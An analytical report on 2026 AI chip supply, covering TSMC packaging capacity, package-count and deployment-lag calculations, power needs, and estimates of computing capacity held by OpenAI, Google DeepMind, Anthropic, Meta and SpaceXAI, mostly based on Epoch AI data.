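### Advanced packaging

In CoWoS packaging, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Analysts measure capacity in wafers per month, and each wafer carries several packages. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but Epoch AI uses a figure of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

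Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026 differ by about a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 by the end of the year, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites a Taiwanese newspaper for a similar number. The lower figure may be an average for the year. Both are well above the 88,000 that DIGITIMES forecast in June 2025 for the end of 2026. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to between 106,000 and 130,000, TSMC could package 1.06 million to 1.2 million wafers during the year.

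Analysts expect customers to take nearly all of it. The forecasts below were made on different dates. KeyBanc's are from the same report as its Rubin forecast, JPMorgan's are from iTiger, and Morgan Stanley's are from GMT8 Press.

| Customer | Main AI chips | Wafers in 2026 | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell, Rubin, Hopper | 650,000 | KeyBanc |
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | 230,000 | JPMorgan |
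| AMD | MI355, MI400 | 80,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| Alchip | Amazon Trainium3 | 50,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| Marvell | Other Amazon Trainium chips | 30,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| MediaTek | Google TPUs | 18,000 | JPMorgan |
| Total | | 1,058,000 | |

Nvidia's row is the least certain. KeyBanc forecast a 76% rise to 650,000 "units", which must be wafers, because the 2025 figure this implies is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 377,000 wafers. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a lower forecast from Morgan Stanley of 595,000 wafers, with TSMC packaging 510,000 and other companies the rest. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* cites 678,000 from the bank UBS. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites the highest figure, 800,000 to 850,000, from a DigiTimes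 report.

Packaging capacity loosened for a time in 2025 but was tight again by July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% to 99% of it in the winter of 2024–25, but only 83% to 86% in the rest of 2025. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described capacity as "extremely tight". In October TSMC was reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20%, but its finance chief said that month that it would ensure enough packaging for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

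TSMC can do little more to increase supply in 2026. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that new equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so a machine ordered after the spring will mostly add to output in 2027. Forecasts for that year have risen quickly. According to LongPort's *Morgan Stanley*, the bank expected 160,000 to 170,000 wafers a month in April. Industry estimates in October put TSMC's target at 227,000.

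### From wafers to packages

Converting packaging capacity into a number of chips takes one formula:

packages per year = wafers per month × 12 × packages per wafer × yield

KeyBanc's figure of 650,000 wafers for Nvidia works out to about 54,000 a month. The yield, or share of packages that work, has passed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and TSMC do not disclose the number of packages per wafer, but Morgan Stanley's forecast of about 5.4 million chips from Nvidia's 510,000 wafers at TSMC implies 10.6 working packages per wafer, or about 10.8 including the 2% that fail.

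54,000 × 12 × 10.8 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9 million packages

At this rate, a million packages require about 94,000 wafers, which is seven weeks or so of Nvidia's supply.

Morgan Stanley's ratio may be too low for Blackwell. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and that the type of packaging wafer it uses costs $17,000. Across all the chips Epoch AI tracks, packaging fell from an average of 19% of component costs to 15%. If the B200 is typical, it costs $960 to $1,220 to package, which implies 14 to 18 packages per wafer. Nvidia's 650,000 wafers would then yield more than 9 million packages.

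Sales so far fit the lower estimate better. Epoch AI's data imply that Nvidia sold about 3.8 million Blackwell packages in the eight months to mid-2026, an annual rate of 5.6 million. Sales were still growing and some capacity went to Rubin, so a full-year total near 7 million is plausible, but a total above 9 million would be surprising. Whichever estimate is right, Morgan Stanley's 5.4 million chips must be packages, because if they were dies, each wafer would hold only about five packages.

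### Expected output by chip

At least two kinds of chip, the B300 and the TPU v7, should each sell more than a million units in 2026 alone. Rubin should sell close to a million. The figures in this table count packages unless noted otherwise.

| Kind | Evidence on 2026 output | Date of evidence | More than a million sold in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | About 1.8–2.3 million sold in the first half, derived from Epoch AI's data | November 2026 | Yes |
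| Rubin | Below 465,000 sold by 25 October, derived from revenue; KeyBanc forecast 1.5 million made, unit unclear | November 2026 for revenue | Possible |
| TPU v7 | About 310,000 in the first quarter, then most of a rising TPU total (Epoch AI) | May and November 2026 | Very likely |
| TPU v8, Broadcom versions | Part of 3.7 million TPUs of all kinds (JPMorgan) | February 2026 | Unclear |
| TPU v8, MediaTek version | 18,000 packaging wafers (JPMorgan) | February 2026 | No |
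| Trainium3 | 50,000 packaging wafers (Morgan Stanley) | Probably mid-2025 | Possible |

For the B300, sales are a better guide than forecasts. Morgan Stanley's July 2025 forecast left only 3 million chips for all of Nvidia's 2026 production other than Rubin, but Nvidia probably sold about 2.8 million Blackwell chips in the first half of the year alone. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales at the end of 2025, and assumes it was about 80% of the chips then in production. Applying those shares to the first-half Blackwell sales gives the table's range of 1.8 million to 2.3 million.

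Rubin's first $20 billion of sales came in the quarter to 25 October, enough for at most 465,000 packages. At the same daily rate, the total would reach at most about 800,000 by the end of December. But Blackwell sales more than doubled from the chip's first large quarter to the next. A similar jump would take Rubin to about a million packages, or somewhat above if its price is close to the B300's. HBM4 supply makes such a jump less certain. KeyBanc expected only 6,000 Rubin racks in 2026, which hold 432,000 packages, and sales by late October may already have come close to that number. Counted in dies, Rubin will almost certainly pass a million.

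Epoch AI estimates 232,000 to 399,000 TPU v7s for the first quarter of 2026 (90% interval). Broadcom then shipped about 800,000 TPUs of all kinds in one quarter, mostly v7s or stronger chips. Growth has probably continued. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its quarter ending in early May, and Constellation Research gives $21.7 billion for the quarter ending around the start of November. These figures include networking and other customers' chips, so they don't show that TPU shipments doubled.

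Buyers had claimed much of this output in advance. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. JPMorgan forecasts 3.7 million TPUs across all versions in 2026, while *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives 4.3 million.

Google is dividing its next generation of TPUs between Broadcom and MediaTek. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter to August, and Morgan Stanley expected mass production of MediaTek's TPU to begin in the second half of the year. JPMorgan's forecasts imply an average of about 15 chips per packaging wafer across all TPUs. At that ratio, MediaTek's 18,000 wafers would yield about 270,000 chips. Broadcom's versions could reach a million only if Google switches from the v7 very quickly.

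Trainium3 output is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to begin processing wafers for it in early 2026 and output to rise mostly in the second half. Alchip's 50,000 packaging wafers would yield about 750,000 chips at the TPU ratio of about 15 per wafer. A smaller package would allow 20 or more per wafer, for a total of at least a million. Most chips packaged in November and December would not reach Amazon until 2027.

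### Testing and server assembly

Nvidia's suppliers test finished packages before server makers install them. Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper did, and Rubin could take as much as seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware. The suppliers therefore need many more test machines to keep output constant.

Most Blackwell chips then go into NVL72 racks. On its August 2025 earnings call, Nvidia put production at about 1,000 racks a week, enough to house about 3.7 million packages a year. To house 6.9 million packages, the industry would have to assemble more than 1,800 racks a week. The sales figures suggest that the industry has been able to expand assembly. KeyBanc cut its forecast of Rubin racks, but blamed memory supply rather than assembly.

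Nvidia may deliver a chip to a server maker rather than to the cloud company that will use it. The deployment lag, the time between the chip's sale and its operation, then includes the time needed to build the server.

### Power and cooling

By Epoch AI's figures, a million GPUs in GB300 systems need about 2.2 gigawatts of IT power, slightly more than a million GB200s need. The 6.9 million packages Nvidia is estimated to produce in 2026 would need about 15 gigawatts, or 18 to 21 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power draw of all AI computing at tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to that of New York state. Nvidia's 2026 output alone would add a large fraction to that total.

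A rack of chips stays idle until it has working cooling and power from the grid or a local plant. Epoch AI lists power delays among the problems that can slow installation across the industry, but notes that detailed evidence on installation times is lacking. The evidence that power is a binding limit on chip numbers in 2026 is therefore weaker than the evidence for memory or packaging, where suppliers have turned customers away or plan to raise prices.

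Chip sales are indirect evidence of whether power shortages are holding back installation, because buyers who could not power their chips for long would eventually stop ordering more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which suggests that power shortages have not stopped the industry as a whole. But a shortage would show up in sales only after a delay, because companies may stockpile chips for a while to secure their place in the queue. Epoch AI also sees signs of slower growth within that period, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect the change from Blackwell to Rubin. Even while total sales grow, a single site can wait many months for its grid connection.

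Money may also become a limit. Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth in spending would then depend on borrowing or cash reserves.

### Deployment lag

Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. Some of the best evidence comes from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. It disclosed that installation took about three months, measured from delivery to the first revenue from the hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". CoreWeave specialises in this work, so the improvement may not be typical.

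Technical faults in a new system can also delay installation. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks reportedly delayed many installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers. The number of working chips was unusually low compared with the number sold during that period. Epoch AI knew of no comparable problem with the GB300 when it published its estimates in September 2026.

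The effect of a lag depends on how quickly sales grow. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which is a doubling about every seven months. When sales grow at a steady exponential rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The chips in operation today are those that vendors had sold one lag ago, so:

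share in operation = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If chips start running three months after they are sold, and the total number sold doubles every seven months, about 74% of the chips sold so far are running (2^(−3/7)). Vendors must therefore have sold about 1.35 million chips for a million to be running. Epoch AI's newer estimate of a nine-month doubling time raises the share to about 79%.

| Lag | Share in operation, doubling every 7 months | Share in operation, doubling every 9 months |
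|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 86% | 89% |
| One quarter | 74% | 79% |
| Two quarters | 55% | 63% |

Using an average lag to estimate how many chips are running can give the wrong number if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work almost immediately. If the number of chips sold doubles every seven months, 54% of all chips sold would be running. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give only 30%.

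The formula also overstates the share of chips running for a new model, because its sales grow much faster than the market. Nvidia had sold about 940,000 B300s by 26 October 2025, roughly 630,000 of them in the preceding quarter. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, only about 310,000, or a third, were running by that date.

Even if Rubin's daily sales more than double after October and every customer installs the chips within a month, fewer than 900,000 packages will be running on 31 December 2026. If installation takes two months or more, the number is below 465,000. The TPU v7 has been on sale longer, and its total sales had probably passed a million by August. The millionth chip would then be running around November 2026 if installation takes one quarter, or in early 2027 if it takes two.

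## How much computing power each frontier lab uses

OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. *AI Chip Users* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers only these five American labs, which Epoch AI believes had the most computing capacity of any developers. The evidence for the end of 2026 is mostly budgets, contracts and forecasts.

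### Owners and users

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three main uses for them: renting them to other companies, supplying the owner's AI lab, and running products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI does not know which use takes the most chips.

In 2025 OpenAI rented nearly all its chips from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025 Google had computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, but DeepMind used less than a third of it. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented, and its lab used less than half. SpaceXAI had nearly all of the chips owned by its parent company, SpaceX, to itself until SpaceX began renting them out in 2026.

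The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, so the five labs had about 38%. If installation takes two quarters, the world total falls to about 12 million and the labs' share rises to around half. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five labs' share was probably below half in both cases. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, video and biology use much of the rest.

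Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and it is debatable whether the chips used for this should count toward the labs' totals. Epoch AI includes these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them and books all the revenue. It leaves them out for OpenAI, which before 2026 booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, so the comparison slightly understates OpenAI's lead.

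### OpenAI: from gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It gave 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI makes three adjustments to the last figure before converting it:

- **Rounding.** OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower.
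- **Meaning.** Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant the power of whole facilities. In the second case, IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
- **Accuracy.** OpenAI's own total may be wrong, so the model multiplies it by a factor that mostly falls between 0.9 and 1.2.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI more likely meant IT power than facility power, because the industry quotes IT power more often. If OpenAI meant facility power, it would have had just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. After the adjustments, the median estimate is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

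Converting megawatts to chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI rents. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in 2025, and it reportedly rents them on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembles the mix Nvidia sold worldwide that year, allowing for the time it takes to install them.

The model divides the added power among chip types by their share of the power needed for all the chips sold. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia selling a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million A100s that need 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60% of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 MW that year, the model would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s. The model then divides each amount by the power per chip to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

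The median result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That is about 890 H100e per megawatt, between the H100's 690 and the GB200's 1,210.

OpenAI's mix of chips may differ from Nvidia's average sales mix, but Epoch AI's interval is wide enough to allow for this. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025. If all of that had gone to H100s, its total at the end of the year would have been about 1.3 million H100e. If it had all gone to GB200s, the total would have been almost 2 million. Both figures are within the interval.

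OpenAI's cloud spending allows a separate check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides by the hourly price of GPU time. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from power, with a wider interval (1.14 million to 2.41 million).

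The implied price is plausible. If spending grew at a steady rate, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025, or about $1.70 per H100e-hour for 1.64 million H100e running all year. Rental prices from SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey work out to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. If spending grew steadily, it was about $10 billion a year at that time, or $3 per hour for each of the 384,000 H100e. One-year H100 rentals cost only a little over $2 per hour by then. Either OpenAI paid unusually high prices, or its spending was lower than steady growth implies, or the power estimate is too low. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates.

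### Google DeepMind: a share of a share

Google does not disclose how much computing power DeepMind gets. Epoch AI starts with all the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. It estimates that 69% of this capacity was running, or 3.42 million H100e, and then estimates DeepMind's part of it:

DeepMind's capacity = running capacity × (Cloud's share × DeepMind's share of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's share of internal use)

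3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The model's own median is 1.58 million, with a 90% interval of 1.01 million to 2.55 million. The high end is 2.5 times the low end, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI. This wider range comes more from uncertainty about DeepMind's share of the running chips, which ranges from 32% to 67%, than from uncertainty about Google's total fleet, which ranges from 4.25 million to 5.85 million.

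The 50% figure for Google Cloud comes from Google's chief financial officer, who said that around half of the company's machine-learning capacity served the Cloud business in 2025. She did not say whether she meant half the power, the money or the computing capacity.

Some of the Cloud half still counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. Epoch AI reasons that this took less than 1 million H100e, because Google probably trails both Anthropic and OpenAI in sales to businesses, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Other companies that rent Google's chips, including Anthropic, use much of the rest. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of the Cloud half at 20% to 60%.

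Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind uses 40% to 80% of the half of Google's computing power that goes to internal work. One reason to assume a high share is that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", most of which is shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind also gets more computing power per dollar, because Google uses its own TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research alone.

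SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because if half the capacity serves Cloud and DeepMind's training takes another 40%, only 10% remains for the consumer version of Gemini, advertising, search, maps and everything else. Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, where recommendation systems may take half of all AI capacity, so there is good reason to doubt the higher estimates for DeepMind.

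### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million H100e, relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a motive to make its own lead look large, and it knew less about Anthropic's data centers than about its own, so Epoch AI allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI also assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2, which delivers less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's chips.

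Spending data suggest a lower number. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, while the memo implies that it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If capacity had been proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had only about 730,000 H100e. But Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic probably provided 500,000 to 700,000 by themselves, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the low spending.

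Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of that capacity went to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Analysts' estimates support an even split, but Meta has published no figures. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. But the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI, so Epoch AI calculates that recommendation systems could have taken as little as 30% of Meta's AI spending without contradicting the statement.

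Meta's lab may also have had some rented chips by then. In the second half of 2025, Meta signed cloud contracts worth about $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but the providers had probably not begun to deliver on most of them. CoreWeave's accounts show that Meta was paying it at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the full contract rate. Epoch AI adds 91,000 H100e for rented chips, which brings the lab's total to 996,000.

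The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centers. Those data centers had at least 554,000 H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of the next group of 110,000 GPUs was also running, and adds 30,000 to 120,000 H100 equivalents for smaller sites and rented capacity.

The table gives Epoch AI's medians in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

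| Lab | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 | 384 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | – | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | – | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Power estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
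| SpaceXAI | – | 203 (171–237) | 615 (551–700) or 635 (587–787) | Chip counts disclosed by SpaceX |

Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's total at 615,000 in its announcement and 635,000 in its documentation. The lower figure is the sum of 554,000 at Colossus and a median of 61,000 elsewhere, so it may leave out the GPUs that were possibly running by December. The 3% difference does not affect the ranking.

OpenAI very probably had more than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and so did DeepMind, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic more likely than not had more than a million, Meta's lab had about an even chance of having that many, and SpaceXAI almost certainly did not. Whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more is uncertain for both 2024 and 2025. DeepMind's 2024 figure is especially weak because Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind's share that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

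### Research and serving users

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, while R&D took the larger share in 2024. Half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 900,000 H100e.

Most R&D computing goes into work done before the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list this work as experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and training models that the company never releases. Epoch AI found that these activities took most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, so the largest single run had much less than half of the company's capacity.

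Anthropic's figures are more recent and come from its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free access took at most another 7%, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models.

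This split may partly reflect a shortage. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it had, so it might have spent more on serving them if it had had more chips. It runs its capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the split can change without new hardware. The figures also measure money, and a dollar may buy a different amount of computing on Trainium chips than on Nvidia's.

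### OpenAI's plans for 2026

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. That is roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, since newer chips usually deliver more computing per dollar. But Epoch AI noted in May that hourly GPU prices had risen by about 30% in 2026. Older fixed-price contracts would protect OpenAI from some of that increase, but new capacity may cost more than planned.

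Forecasts of electrical power point to similar growth. Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI reached that level and used GB200s for all the added power, it would have about 5.5 million to 6.7 million H100e. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow about fourfold, to 7 million H100e. OpenAI's internal forecast is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

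OpenAI's 2026 capacity will be harder to estimate from power alone because it has signed contracts for AMD chips, Amazon's Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom. Nvidia's sales will also become a less reliable guide to the chips OpenAI uses.

### Anthropic's spending and contracts

Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives the same quarterly figure, from the company's amended filing. Anthropic's figures are money already spent, while OpenAI's annual figure is a budget.

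Part of the increase comes from higher prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*).

Much of Anthropic's new capacity comes from SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The deal has since grown, and according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026. Payments could total $120.5 billion by 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after minimum periods that end in January and March 2027.

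SpaceX's accounts suggest that the rental had already expanded by the summer. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That is about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month. Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term capacity, so the two figures may describe largely the same purchase.

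Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic also grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Adding this and Colossus 1 to the estimate for the end of 2025 gives about 1.67 million H100e by mid-2026, without counting Colossus 2 or any new capacity from Google.

Anthropic's other large contracts cover many years, and only some provide chips in 2026. The table uses the terms Tom's Hardware reported from the original filing.

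| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Broadcom | TPUs, on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | Some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 |
| AMD | MI450 | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

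Two more contracts, with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, add about $86 billion and run into 2033 and 2034. The amended filing puts total commitments at about $895 billion, but Hindustan Times reports that only about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. The $70 billion is the better guide to near-term growth, and is 1.75 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending.

Whether Anthropic can afford the later payments depends on its sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. A revenue shortfall would threaten the plans for 2027 and later more than the chips arriving in 2026, because Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

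Anthropic is also moving away from relying entirely on rented cloud computing. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. The Broadcom leases are also for equipment rather than cloud services.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue by renting out data centers, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, also credits the Grok models and the purchase of Cursor, but payments attributed to Anthropic alone made up about two-thirds of the total.

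Google, another tenant, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month. The start-up Reflection AI has a contract for $150 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that Google's GPUs are Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e. Google's price works out to roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found a price of $3.30 per hour for a GB200 on a long contract.

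Such price differences make 2026 spending a poor measure of capacity. If Anthropic paid SpaceX the same rate as Google did, the $5 billion it spent there in the third quarter paid for about 500,000 H100e. The other $5 billion of its computing bill would have paid for 1.1 million to 1.5 million at $1.50 to $2 per hour, for a quarterly average of 1.6 million to 2 million in total. At $1.70 per hour for everything, the same $10 billion would have paid for 2.7 million.

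Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX's own capacity reached 1.7 GW on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI's estimates put the two Colossus sites at about 830,000 H100 equivalents in spring, when SpaceX reported 1.0 GW. At the same ratio, 1.7 GW corresponds to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for mid-2026.

Epoch AI subtracts Colossus 1 from this total and estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e for itself. Unless SpaceX has added many more chips, that estimate is probably too high for the end of the year, because Google's rental removes about 280,000 H100e and Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 removes more.

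Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. At the price Google pays, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent around 940,000 H100e. Including the Google and Reflection contracts, SpaceX would rent out about 1.3 million and keep 0.8 million for SpaceXAI. This split assumes that Anthropic pays the same price as Google and that Colossus 2 expands as expected. A cancellation in 2027 would return much of the capacity to SpaceX.

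### Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026

Less new evidence is available for Google DeepMind. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning capacity to serve Cloud in 2026, much as in 2025. DeepMind's capacity should therefore grow roughly in line with Google's total, unless its share of Cloud or non-Cloud capacity changes. Alphabet-level spending rose to $5.4 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate about 30% above the 2025 total. Google's rental of computing capacity from SpaceX could support either DeepMind or Google's cloud customers.

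Meta's cloud contracts should add more capacity in 2026 than in 2025. CoreWeave said its $14.2 billion contract with Meta would come into operation during the year, and Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave in April. For simplicity, Epoch AI attributes all of this rented capacity to Meta Superintelligence Labs, although Meta could also use it for recommendations. Meta may also start renting out some of its own chips.

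## Whether one lab uses more than a million chips of one kind

Anthropic uses more than a million Trainium2 chips, as it announced on 20 April 2026. No other frontier lab has made a comparable public statement about a single chip model. OpenAI probably had slightly more than a million GPUs at the end of 2025, but they were of two main generations, and neither had reached a million. OpenAI will probably have more than a million Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. Google DeepMind may have a million of one older TPU model. Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI probably do not have a million of any kind.

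### Anthropic's Trainium2 chips

The companies' statements about Trainium2 seem to conflict. On 23 October 2025, Anthropic described Amazon's Project Rainier as having "hundreds of thousands of AI chips". Six days later, Amazon announced that Rainier was fully operational with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and that it expected Anthropic's model, Claude, to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) also gave the million as a year-end figure. But on the same day, Albergotti (2025) wrote in Semafor's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude was already running on a million chips, all of them part of Rainier.

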